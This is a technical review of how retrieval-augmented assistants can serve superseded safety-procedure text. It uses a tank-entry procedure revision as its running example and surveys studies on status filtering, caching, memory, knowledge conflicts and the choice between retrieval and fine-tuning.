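Age weighting needs only a date for each document, which makes it attractive to a site with poor records. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, tested a common form:

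score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age / h)

Here α is the weight given to similarity, and h is the half-life, the time it takes for the recency bonus to halve. Grofsky's defaults were α = 0.7 and h = 14 days.

With these values, an email quoting an old reading can outrank the current revision of P-12. On 15 July, Revision 5 has been in force for 136 days and its bonus has almost vanished, so it scores 0.57 despite a similarity of 0.82. A supervisor's email from 13 July quotes the old hatch reading and has a similarity of only 0.70, but it scores 0.76 because it is two days old.

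Grofsky tested age weighting on 4,500 records of software vulnerabilities, using five requests for the latest ones on a topic. Ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant record in the top ten. Adding age weighting did so for two of the five requests with α at 0.7 and for three with α at 0.3. However, the share of relevant records in the top ten fell from 84 per cent with similarity alone to 76 per cent with α at 0.7 and 68 per cent with α at 0.3. The default values also failed completely on a collection of computer login records until Grofsky retuned them.

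In four of the five cases, the newest record was not among the 50 best matches, so re-ranking those 50 could not have found it. Sites that use status filters should also apply them to the whole index, because picking 50 passages by similarity and then removing the superseded ones may leave none.

Security teams often need information about the newest vulnerability, but safety procedures do not gradually become less valid as they age. An eight-year-old isolation procedure may still work because the switchgear has not changed. De Martim similarly argues that a legal rule stops applying because of a formal event, such as repeal, which software cannot infer from the rule's age or how often people mention it.

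*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) combines a document's age with other signals, including source reliability and user feedback. Each document's confidence value halves every 30 days unless people use or approve the document. A value of 0.85 falls to 0.11 after 90 days. The software treats documents below 0.15 as dormant and ranks them lower. An emergency procedure that nobody has needed for months would therefore drop in the ranking, while a frequently used one would stay near the top.

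In Xu's test on artificial company policies, plain similarity search ranked a superseded document first for 35 per cent of questions about current rules. The full method reduced this to 13.3 per cent, and a simpler mixture of similarity and age reduced it to 6.7 per cent. Xu counted these errors using a status field that already marked the old documents as deprecated, so excluding every document with that mark would have reduced the figure to zero.

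The retrieval system can still use age to rank documents that have no status, such as shift notes about a faulty pump, but it should not use age to choose between two revisions of a procedure.

### Records that are wrong or too broad

A single typing error can defeat the filter, such as a controller entering 1 May instead of 1 March as the start date for Revision 5. If the software calculates Revision 4's end date from that start date, it will keep returning the hatch reading for two more months, with a correct citation and no warning. If the controller enters the two dates separately, Revision 4 still ends on 28 February. From 1 March the search finds no P-12 in force, so the assistant refuses to answer and somebody investigates.

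With separate dates, the software can also check daily that each procedure has exactly one revision or withdrawal notice in force on every day of the coming year. In February, this check would report the two-month gap before any crew encountered it. It would not catch a mistake that a controller repeated in both dates.

The software must also keep Revision 4 until Revision 5 takes effect, although the register links the two from 10 February. If the new monitors arrive late and the site postpones Revision 5 to 15 March, the controller must also postpone the end date of Revision 4 and decide whether the ventilation rule should still start on 1 March.

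A partly superseded procedure needs a separate status for each part. If a new document replaces only step 6 of P-12, marking the whole procedure "superseded" hides the other steps, while leaving it "in force" keeps the old step 6 searchable. *An Ontology-Driven Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025) gives each part of a law its own versions. An amendment to one chapter creates a new version of that chapter and of the larger units that contain it, while everything else keeps its existing version. To find the law as it stood on a given date, the software takes each part's most recent version before that date.

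For P-12, this would return the new step 6 together with the unchanged steps around it. For a temporary change like the one for Tank 3, the software would also need to record an end date or create another version of the step on 1 July. Otherwise, the most recent version on 15 July would still be the one with ventilation.

### Local copies that return

The safest rule for files without a register entry, such as slides and emails, is to exclude them from any search for instructions. This removes some useful material that staff may miss. A site could keep that material in a separate search for background information, which the assistant never uses to tell anyone how to do a job.

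Re-uploaded files are a particular risk because they look new. If an engineer tidies a shared folder on 10 April and uploads a copy of Revision 4, the copy will have a later file date than Revision 5. Yadav tested a similar sequence with a memory system that replaces an old fact when it reads a new one. The system answered 98.5 per cent of questions correctly after 130 changes. When Yadav entered the old statements again, the system treated them as new and its accuracy fell to 10.8 per cent.

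After seeing the failure, Yadav added a rule that stops the system from restoring any value it has already retired. This raised accuracy to 97.7 per cent, but Yadav tested the rule on the same cases. If the site finds a fault in Revision 5 and reissues the old wording as Revision 6, the rule will also make the software reject it.

Yadav proves that no system can distinguish an approved return to old wording from the unapproved arrival of an old copy using only the text and the order of arrival, because in both cases the old wording arrives, then the new, then the old again. Software should therefore accept a new revision only from the document-control system, and treat an uploaded file as a copy, whatever its date.

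File dates can also mislead the model. Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of current and outdated documents without changing their contents, and accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. Any date the assistant displays beside a passage should be the effective date from the register.

### Late indexes and saved answers

Many search systems copy fields from the register into the index on a schedule, perhaps every night. If the site withdraws a procedure at nine in the morning because somebody has been hurt, the assistant can keep giving the withdrawn steps until the next update. Such stale answers are a design fault, because the correct status was available in the register.

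The assistant should check a document's status in the live register when someone asks a question. The index can still hold the text, which rarely changes. If the register is unavailable, the assistant should say so and give no instructions.

The site can also load new text early, adding Revision 5 to the index on 10 February, because the filter hides it until 1 March. If somebody forgets to load it, the search on 1 March finds Revision 5 in the register but no passages from it, and the assistant stops. This safeguard works only if the software excludes Revision 4 by date, whether or not the new text has been loaded.

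A cache of saved answers can bypass all these checks. Companies reuse an earlier answer to a similar question because this is faster and cheaper than running the model again. In *FinCacheServe*, Zeng and Jin (2026) built a cache for questions about company financial filings. It stores each answer with the versions of the documents behind it and a code computed from the retrieved passages. It also keeps a list of the answers that depend on each document. When a document changes, the software deletes those answers before anyone can reuse them.

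In a test of 208 requests during which documents changed, this cache returned no answers based on outdated versions, while four caches without the checks each returned 46. In a longer test, a system that saved only search results still produced one outdated response, so saved search results need the same checks.

Version checks alone would not be enough for P-12, because its rules can change without any edit to a document. For example, an answer about Tank 3 saved on 15 March includes ventilation, and both documents behind it are still the same versions on 1 July. The software should set each saved answer to expire on the first day that any of its documents starts or stops applying. It should also delete saved answers about a procedure when a new temporary change amends it, even though the procedure's revision number stays the same.

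*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) describes a cache for answers drawn from web pages, whose owners don't announce changes in advance. The cache uses a saved answer's age and subject to estimate the chance that it is out of date, and reuses the answer if that chance is no more than 10 per cent. A plant has no reason to accept such a risk when its own register records each change.

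Their work also shows that a cache can easily match the wrong question. They collected 20 pairs of similar-looking questions about different things, such as the prices of two iPhone models. Matching on similarity alone would have reused the answer in all 20 cases, and adding a check on names prevented 15 of them. In a plant's cache, "What do I need before entering Tank 1?" and the same question about Tank 3 differ by one character. The software should require an exact match on the tank, the procedure and the job date before it reuses an answer. Otherwise, the Tank 3 crew could receive the Tank 1 answer, which leaves out the ventilation.

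## Why answers keep old content when the current text is supplied

Suppose every filter works, and on 15 April the software gives the model only Revision 5 of P-12. If the technician still receives the old instruction that one gas reading at the hatch is enough, it must have come from the model's weights.

A model calculates the probability of each next token from the supplied text and its weights together, with no separate stage for choosing between them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites research that found some parts of a network mainly recall learned facts while others mainly copy information from the supplied text. When a revision changes "one reading" to "readings at three depths", the recalling parts raise the probability of the old wording and the copying parts raise the probability of the new wording.

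A different conflict arises when the model receives both revisions, perhaps because a technician pasted an old permit into the question. The model can then copy the old instruction into its answer.

Either conflict can end in four ways. The answers below are for Tank 1 on 15 April.

| Outcome | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Follows the current text | "Take readings at three depths and monitor the air continuously." |
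| Follows the old text | "Take one reading at the hatch." |
| Blends the two | "Take one reading at the hatch, then monitor the air continuously." |
| Drops a condition | "Take readings at three depths." |

The blended answer describes a procedure that never existed. It is also easy to trust, because a supervisor who remembers that Revision 5 introduced continuous monitoring may see it mentioned and assume the answer is current. Everything in the last answer is correct, but a crew that follows it will get no warning if gas builds up during the job.

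### When models override a document

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions about stable facts, such as who directed a film. Each model first answered without any document, then received the question again with a sentence that contradicted the facts, for example by naming the wrong director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent.

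The models resisted more when their own first answer stayed in the chat and the next message stated that a new source disagreed. In this version, Claude followed the contradicting sentence 85.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 per cent. Most of the resistance concerned well-known facts, which Jeripity Venkata identified by page views of the relevant Wikipedia article. The table shows the percentage of the time each model followed the sentence.

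| Model | Well-known facts, sentence alone | Well-known facts, after its own answer | Little-known facts, after its own answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 71.7 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 94.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 94.5 | 96.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 53.8 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 43.4 | 64.4 |

One site's sampling depths are very obscure, so most models will probably use the depths in the supplied text. Fine-tuning on old documents could change that by teaching the model the hatch reading as thoroughly as a widely known fact.

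The contradicting sentences in this experiment were false, so the models were right not to follow them. A genuine revision is more plausible, and the assistant's instructions can identify it as the approved procedure, so an assistant at a plant may keep old content less often than these figures suggest.

Jeripity Venkata also told the models to answer only from the document, and on 100 of the questions, all five followed the document every time. The instruction is easy to add, but the test did not include an earlier answer in the conversation, so it doesn't show what would happen to a supervisor who asked about Tank 1 in February and continues the same chat in March. The instruction also makes a model more likely to follow Revision 4 if the search returns that instead, as Ahmed and colleagues found with outdated documents.

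Other experiments have found far more resistance. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) reports that when three open models, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, were each tested on nearly 5,900 questions, a contradicting passage changed only 42 to 54 per cent of their answers. Earlier studies disagreed just as widely, and Jeripity Venkata attributes much of that disagreement to how the researchers wrote the passages. Models tended to resist a passage if one name had been swapped but the other details still matched the original, whereas they accepted passages written fluently around the new fact.

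A badly edited procedure could have the same weakness. If Revision 5 changes the gas test on page nine but keeps "record the hatch reading" on page twelve, the current document itself supports the old answer.

### Old and new text side by side

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much one outdated statement harms a model's answers. They gave the model four numbered statements for each of 74 questions about facts that had changed, and told it that higher numbers were newer and replaced lower ones. In one version, the model received the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, it received the newest statement, the outdated one and two unrelated ones.

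Both models tested answered every question correctly without the outdated statement. When it was included, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3 14B. All 50 wrong answers gave the old value.

The new statements were invented, while the old ones often matched common knowledge. For example, the newest statement named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the outdated one named Pierre Beaumarchais, the play's real author. Both the outdated statement and the models' training could therefore have led to the old answer, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Both influences would also be present if an assistant fine-tuned on Revision 4 received a page of it. An assistant that had not been trained on P-12 might do better.

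In a related test on 100 questions, Poikarayil and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45 to 32 per cent when they raised the amount of retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, although the text included the newest statement every time. A site that retrieves more passages to catch a withdrawal notice may therefore get worse answers to other questions.

### ChronoEvo: recognising a revision and carrying it over in full

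The invented facts in these experiments were single names. A revised procedure usually has several parts, and an answer can get some of them right. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* with ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 real changes to recommendations in clinical guidelines. To build the set, they took the guideline histories behind TempoMed-Bench and used GPT-5 to compare the full text of each earlier guideline with its successor and list the clinically important changes. GPT-5 then checked the 1,849 candidates in a separate pass and rejected 140.

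The benchmark has three conditions, which differ in what the model receives:

- Full evidence: the clinical topic, the old recommendation and passages from the new guideline, with the year of each.
- Prior only: the topic and the old recommendation, with its year.
- Closed book: the topic alone.

All the scores below come from the full-evidence condition, the one that resembles an assistant supplied with the right document. The model had to write the updated recommendation, and GPT-5 graded it in three ways. Recognition means the answer reflects the direction of the change. Clinical correctness means it agrees with current guidance. Full incorporation means it contains every clinically important part of the revision. "Take readings at three depths" would count as recognition of the change to P-12, but not as full incorporation.

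The table shows seven of the 14 models, with scores in per cent.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |

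Every model recognised many more revisions than it fully incorporated. The gap was 20 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, and 37 points at its widest. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, but the gap did not narrow by a statistically significant amount in any of these comparisons. MedGemma's medical training did not give it an obvious advantage over general models of similar size.

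Zeng and colleagues examined Qwen3 4B's answers in most detail. The model recognised 94.5 per cent of replacements, in which new guidance takes the place of old guidance on the same point, as with P-12's gas test. It fully incorporated only 41.1 per cent of them, its lowest rate for any type of revision, compared with 72.0 per cent of removals. However, the set contains only 73 replacements and 75 removals, and the overall variation between the 12 types of revision could be due to chance.

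#### Missing parts and leftover parts

An incomplete answer may lack something new or keep something old, but keeping old content was much rarer. Qwen3 4B retained clinically meaningful outdated guidance in 5.9 per cent of its answers and combined incompatible old and new guidance in 4.5 per cent. Since 41.5 per cent of its answers were incomplete, at most about one incomplete answer in seven contained outdated guidance. Common faults in the others included missing qualifications, recommendations that were too strong or too weak, and the wrong group of patients.

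Some revisions left more old content behind than others:

| Type of revision | Answers with outdated content (%) | A comparable change to P-12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength or certainty | 10.7 | "Should ventilate" becomes "must ventilate" |
| Wider group | 10.6 | A rule for Tank 3 now covers all tanks |
| Narrower group | 9.2 | A rule for all tanks now covers only Tank 3 |
| Addition | 3.0 | A new step requires a rescue line |

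Zeng and colleagues also found that answers kept more old content when a revision changed how staff carry out a clinical procedure than when it added material, after adjusting for differences such as length and the number of years between guidelines.

The experiment probably produced answers with more old content than a well-filtered plant assistant would, because the prompt always included the old recommendation and asked the model to update it. The prompt also asked for a direct and concise recommendation, which may have encouraged omissions, but technicians want short answers too. The odds that Qwen3 4B would fully incorporate a revision fell by about half for each standard deviation of extra length in the new recommendation, so P-12 is at greater risk of being only partly incorporated than a one-line rule.

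#### A stronger prompt and a clinical check

Zeng and colleagues then gave Qwen3 4B a stronger instruction to put the new guideline ahead of conflicting or outdated advice. Outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 per cent of answers, mixtures of old and new fell from 4.5 to 2.7 per cent, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2 to 82.6 per cent. Full incorporation barely changed, from 58.5 to 59.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. An instruction about which text to prefer does not stop the model from leaving out a condition.

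To check whether GPT-5's grading made clinical sense, two surgeons graded 300 answers without seeing its marks. The sample included extra cases of some types of revision, such as replacements. The surgeons judged that 92.3 per cent of the answers recognised the revision, 79.3 per cent were clinically correct and 52.0 per cent were complete. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong and the other 83 still agreed with current guidance. A plant would have to make the same distinction, because an answer that omits continuous monitoring could kill someone, while one that omits the form number is a nuisance.

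### Old answers in the assistant's memory

Some assistants save notes between conversations so users don't have to repeat themselves. On 27 February an assistant might save "Tank 1 entry: one gas reading at the hatch" after talking to a supervisor. On 1 March the site corrects the search index, but the note is stored separately and doesn't change. When the supervisor asks again on 2 March, the software gives the assistant both Revision 5 from the index and the saved note about the hatch reading.

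Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, used 40 invented people with changing plans and preferences to study what memory systems record when a fact changes or somebody cancels a plan. One of the systems was FR-Bank, which they had introduced in *Fortunate Recall* (2026). After 72 per cent of the changes that replaced an old fact, FR-Bank still held an active entry stating the old fact. It also made the opposite error, marking 5,968 entries as stale when the reference answers called for about 102.

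A simple repair is to keep only the newest entry on each subject. Mullick and Tüzün found that this missed the relevant record in all 26 cases where the user had cancelled something, because a cancellation may not be the newest entry on the subject it cancels, as in P-09.

Unmarked copies of outdated text are also a problem. In 35 of 89 sets of retrieved entries, an unmarked entry repeated the outdated value. Mullick and Tüzün examined 272 outdated lines and found 187 filed under a different subject from the copy the system had marked. A site that deletes the note on "Tank 1 entry" could miss another on "permit for Tank 1: single reading". The study did not score answers, so it shows how old entries remain but not how often they mislead anyone.

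In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier fact outdated without directly contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions having broken a leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2 per cent of the test questions correctly.

Success depended heavily on how the question was worded. For simpler changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 92 per cent of the time when asked directly whether the old fact still held, but only 30 per cent of the time when the question was worded as if it did. Technicians often ask the second kind of question: "Since Tank 1 only needs the hatch reading, will the two-metre hose do?" An official revision states what has changed, so the conflict should be easier for a plant assistant to detect than in these scenarios, which only hinted at the change.

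Answers were often wrong even when the system had found the new information. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o mini. When questions took the old fact for granted, LightMem retrieved the new information 77.5 per cent of the time, but 99 per cent of its answers in those cases were still wrong. It had rarely corrected its memory beforehand. When new information arrived, it often found the matching old entry but marked only 3.3 per cent of those entries as needing an update.

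Chao and colleagues built a system, CUPMem, that checks related older entries whenever new information arrives and marks the ones that no longer hold. The same language model scored 8.7 per cent overall when it read the conversation history directly and 68.0 per cent with CUPMem. CUPMem resisted outdated assumptions in about three quarters of cases, but it applied the new fact in ordinary planning questions less than half the time.

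A larger model or a larger memory may not help. *Supersede* (2026) reports that neither closed the gap for assistants that must keep a limited set of notes up to date, but that training a small model on the task nearly doubled its accuracy.

Identifying outdated notes is easier for a plant than for CUPMem, because the plant's register already records which revision replaced which. If notes are labelled with the procedure number and revision they came from, the software can delete them when that revision is no longer in force. Conclusions drawn from the old rule, such as a note that the two-metre hose is long enough, need to be labelled and deleted in the same way. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which, so that a change to one triggers a review of those that depend on it.

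Keeping instructions out of memory altogether would be safer still. The assistant can remember that a supervisor works on Tank 1 and look up P-12 each time. If a procedure used during a conversation changes, the software should also start a new conversation, since Jeripity Venkata found that models defend answers they have already given.

### Showing only the current text

Poikarayil and colleagues found that both models sometimes gave the old value even though the prompt explained which statements were newer. This strengthens the case for excluding superseded passages instead of labelling them.

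Removing too much old content causes a different error. FR-Bank normally hides every entry that is no longer active, and in its developers' evaluation it passed only 5 per cent of questions about cancelled facts. The same error could occur at a plant if a filter hid both P-09 and the notice that withdrew it.

The current text should also be complete. If the site issues a revision as a list of changes ("in step 6, replace 'one reading' with 'readings at three depths'"), the model has to combine the list with the old procedure, which puts the old wording back in its input. The document controller can avoid this by publishing the full revised text and supplying only that to the assistant. An auditor who wants to compare revisions needs both, so comparisons belong in a separate function that labels its output as history.

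Even perfect filtering would not supply the conditions that models leave out, which were the larger problem in ChronoEvo.

### Quoting the steps word for word

A model can leave out a condition whenever it rewrites a procedure. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test in which models worked from unfamiliar manuals. A user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the safe alternative it wrote left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, which was in the manual it had received.

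The best of the ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks. A task counted as solved only if the answer met every requirement, and tasks averaged 16.6 requirements each. These models are now several versions old, so the percentage is out of date. The drone answer still illustrates how a model can reject an obvious danger and then omit a routine safeguard.

Verbatim quotation removes the rewriting. For a request for instructions, the process could be:

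1. The search finds the passages in force.
2. The model returns the numbers of the steps that answer the question, without their wording.
3. The software copies those steps from the approved document and displays them with the title, revision and effective date.
4. Any explanation from the model appears separately, below the steps.

The model cannot blend the hatch reading into a step it doesn't write. If the model writes the quotation itself, the software has to compare it with the source character by character, because one changed word can reverse an instruction.

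None of these studies tested quotation as a remedy. The omissions in ChronoEvo and the lower scores on longer recommendations support it only indirectly. A model can also quote too little. If the gas readings are in steps 4 to 6 and continuous monitoring is in step 7, an answer that quotes only steps 4 to 6 is accurate but dangerous. Procedure writers could reduce this risk by marking steps and warnings that must appear together, so that the software always displays the whole group and any temporary change that applies.

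Quotation is less useful when a technician asks whether a two-metre hose is long enough, because no step in the procedure contains the answer. The assistant can quote the required depths, but somebody still has to compare them with the hose's length.

### Checking each step against its source

A check can start from the answer or from the procedure. If it starts from the answer, the software searches Revision 5 for support for each instruction in the answer. Revision 5 doesn't support "One reading at the hatch", so the check catches the old and blended answers in the P-12 example. "Take readings at three depths" passes because nothing in it is wrong.

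To catch the missing monitor, the software has to check the answer for each item on a list of the procedure's requirements. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined 17,502 of the requirements used to score answers in CL-bench and traced 95.5 per cent of them to the material supplied with the task, mostly to explicit statements. A model could therefore draft much of the list for P-12 from the text of Revision 5, and the people who approve the revision could correct it before the effective date.

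Using a language model as the checker brings back some of the original problem. The published percentages from the surgeons' review imply that GPT-5 passed 30 of the 144 answers the surgeons judged incomplete, or about one in five, even though it was given the correct recommendation each time. *Task Matters* (2026) also reports that conflicts between learned and supplied knowledge bias models when they act as judges. If the site fine-tunes the assistant and the checker on the same archive, both may accept the hatch reading.

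Ordinary software can check more reliably than a model that a quotation matches the source, that every step in a marked group is present, and that numbers and units agree. A model, preferably one the site has not trained on its old procedures, then has to judge only the explanation. If any check fails, the software can discard the answer and display the whole gas-testing section of Revision 5.

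## Retrieval and fine-tuning compared

Most experiments on updating a model test one method at a time, each with its own facts and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. A few studies have tested retrieval, fine-tuning and sometimes knowledge editing on the same changes with the same questions. None used safety procedures, and most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than the best current ones.

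### Facts with dates

For *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) collected 513 facts dated between January 2024 and October 2025, such as who became the world's richest person on a particular day. They gave these facts to models whose training data ended before 2024. Some test questions needed one fact from one date, some needed a list of facts from several dates, and some combined facts about different subjects. They also asked about earlier events to check whether the update had damaged older knowledge. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

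| Method | Before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| MEMIT (editing) | 25 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| WISE (editing) | 47 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning (low-rank adaptation) | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 |
| Plain retrieval | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 |
| Chronos (retrieval with a timeline) | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 |

Plain retrieval beat fine-tuning by 9 points on single dates and by 36 on lists. Model editing barely worked. In one example, the model edited with WISE named Elon Musk as the richest person on all five dates tested, which was right for only two. A model edited this way might give the same gas test for 15 February and 15 April, even if the procedure had been revised in between.

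Plain retrieval did badly on events before 2024 because the document store held nothing that old and the prompt told the model to use only retrieved facts. The model had not forgotten the events, since its weights had not changed. Chronos, the method Liu and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by prompting the model to recall older events itself. When Liu and colleagues removed that step, GPT-4o's score on the older questions fell from 64 to 6 per cent. For questions about the past, a plant could instead retrieve Revision 4 from its archive.

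### Half a million updates

A much larger test used WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers that Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The changes covered February to July 2024. The researchers applied them in eight batches to five models and tested each model after every batch. These are the average scores for Llama 3 8B, in per cent:

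| Method | Original question | Reworded | Different style | Two-step question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No update | 47 | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| Fine-tuning | 63 | 56 | 47 | 43 |
| Fine-tuning with merging | 65 | 60 | 56 | 48 |
| Retrieval | 99 | 86 | 75 | 50 |

"Merging" means mixing the new weights with the previous ones after each batch, in a ratio of one to three. This limited the forgetting that otherwise built up after about 100,000 updates. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits, and WISE fell back to its starting accuracy within 10,000 edits.

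The 99 per cent score makes retrieval look better than it is, because the store contained the test questions and their answers. The "different style" column is closer to what a technician would ask, since it used questions reworded in the voice of, for example, a detective or a pirate. The store also held only the updates, not the facts they replaced, so it posed little of the risk that Revision 4 poses in a plant's index.

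Retrieval helped little on two-step questions. An example is whether a two-metre hose is long enough for Tank 1, since one document gives the sampling depths and another gives the length of the hose. The search found both facts only 10 per cent of the time, and even then the models often failed to combine them.

An earlier comparison, *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (2024), found a similar pattern. After many successive edits, fine-tuning and direct changes to the weights scored close to zero in some tests, while methods that looked up each edit stayed accurate.

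### Where fine-tuning won

Better training data can reverse the ranking. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented elections, typhoons and football tournaments for 2030 to 2035, so that no model could already know about them. They then taught three small models 542 of these facts.

With ordinary fine-tuning, 12 per cent of answers were correct. With the facts in the prompt, 54 to 63 per cent were correct, depending on the model. The researchers' own training method, SYNAPSE, reached 65 to 79 per cent. It uses a stronger model to write news articles about the events, along with questions and examples of good and bad answers. The good answers include reasoning, and the bad ones include outdated facts and needless refusals.

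SYNAPSE's advantage came mainly from questions about the consequences of an event, such as its economic effects. Prompting was better at recalling single facts, and in 64 per cent of the cases where it beat SYNAPSE, the answer involved a number, such as a typhoon's exact wind speed. SYNAPSE's weakness with numbers is serious for P-12, because the part that changed is the number of readings.

Most of these facts were additions, so the test resembles adding a new procedure more than revising an existing one. In a smaller test, Zheng and colleagues replaced 100 existing facts with false ones. SYNAPSE correctly answered 77 per cent of new questions affected by the replacements, compared with 33 per cent for a retrieval method that follows links between facts. Retrieval did better on questions whose answers should have stayed the same, with 67 per cent correct compared with 52 per cent for SYNAPSE.

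Fine-tuning on questions with answers also outperformed retrieval in a test on events from 2024. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about the events and tested three 7-billion-parameter models. The models answered 32 to 39 per cent correctly after training on the event articles, 65 to 75 per cent with retrieval, and 81 to 88 per cent after training on questions with answers.

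Different language models wrote the training and test questions, but both sets were based on the same short passages, so the training may have covered many of the tested facts. The fine-tuned models had also practised the multiple-choice format. On school science questions, which involved no new events, the same kind of training raised scores from 34–46 per cent to 78–87 per cent. Much of fine-tuning's lead may therefore have come from learning how to choose among the options.

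### When the search fails

In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) tested regular updates by adding 283 comparisons of cancer treatments, published since the start of 2025, to five small models in 48 weekly batches. The basic question was whether one treatment was better than, worse than or no different from another. Other questions reworded it, swapped the treatments or asked for treatment advice without mentioning the comparison.

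The table shows how much Llama 3.1 8B's scores changed, in percentage points. SEEKR is a fine-tuning method that repeats some earlier examples to reduce forgetting.

| Method | Basic question | Reworded | Swapped | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEEKR | +66.1 | +52.5 | +31.7 | +1.9 |
| Keyword retrieval | +10.8 | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| Similarity search | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Correct abstract supplied | +29.5 | +20.1 | +26.7 | +47.3 |
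| MEMIT | −8.4 | −12.6 | −18.2 | −29.9 |

Fine-tuning easily beat both kinds of search on the first three types of question. Keyword search put the right study in its top three results for 40 per cent of the basic questions, and similarity search did so for 27 per cent. For advice questions, which named the disease but not the treatments, the figures were 0 and 3 per cent.

But fine-tuning hardly changed the advice, while supplying the correct abstract improved it by 36 to 47 points across the five models. These figures come from the paper's full results, although its appendix describes the gains on open-ended questions as weak even with the right evidence. Planning a tank entry is more like giving advice than answering the basic question, so this result supports retrieval, provided the search can find the document.

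Fine-tuning also lost some of its earlier improvements. With SEEKR, Llama improved by 53 points on the latest batch but only 37 on earlier ones. With a simpler method that repeated no earlier examples, the improvements were 54 and 25 points. A plant that updates its model every week could correct P-12 in March and lose the correction by June, even if P-12 had not changed again.

### Replacing pages a model has already learned

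P-12 is a revised document, and Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained models on revised documents in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*. They took 9,171 Wikipedia pages from the training data of OLMo 7B and replaced them with their latest versions. They continued training OLMo and two Llama models on the updated pages, then compared the best result from any stage of training with retrieval from the same pages. They scored each answer by the percentage of the correct answer's words that it contained.

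For subjects that appeared often in earlier training data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63 per cent with either method. For rarer subjects, it scored 55 per cent with retrieval and 47 per cent with training. One site's tank procedure is an extremely rare subject. OLMo's average scores followed the same pattern, but it reached at least 60 per cent on 33 of the 100 subjects with training, compared with 25 with retrieval.

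Choosing the best stage of training afterwards also gave fine-tuning an advantage over retrieval. The models repeatedly learned facts and then forgot them, while the loss continued to fall. When Mousavi and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model for 100 passes through the 100 main pages, its recall peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed. An engineer who watched only the loss would have kept training well past that peak.

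### What a safety procedure needs

Accuracy is only part of the comparison. The table assumes that the retrieval system uses status filters.

| Need | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Knowledge editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time from approval to correct answer | Text can go in early and become active on the effective date | Training, then retesting of all procedures | A quick edit, then the same retesting |
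| Withdrawal | The filter hides the steps and the assistant shows the notice | Retraining without the document, but similar public advice may remain | No new answer to insert |
| Traceability to a revision | The answer can display the procedure, revision and step | Records show what the site trained on, not what produced an answer | The edit log has the same limit |
| Use in reasoning | Good with the right passages, weak when the search misses one | Sometimes better on consequences, weaker on exact numbers | Poor in most tests |
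| Work without a network | Needs the model, documents and index on the device | Needs only the model on the device | Usually needs only the model |
| Cost per change | Very low, but each answer costs more | Training and a full retest | A cheap edit and a full retest |

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that the source of an answer is difficult to trace when a model stores knowledge in its weights. A fine-tuned assistant can write "P-12 Revision 5" under its answer, but it generates that citation the same way as the rest of the text.

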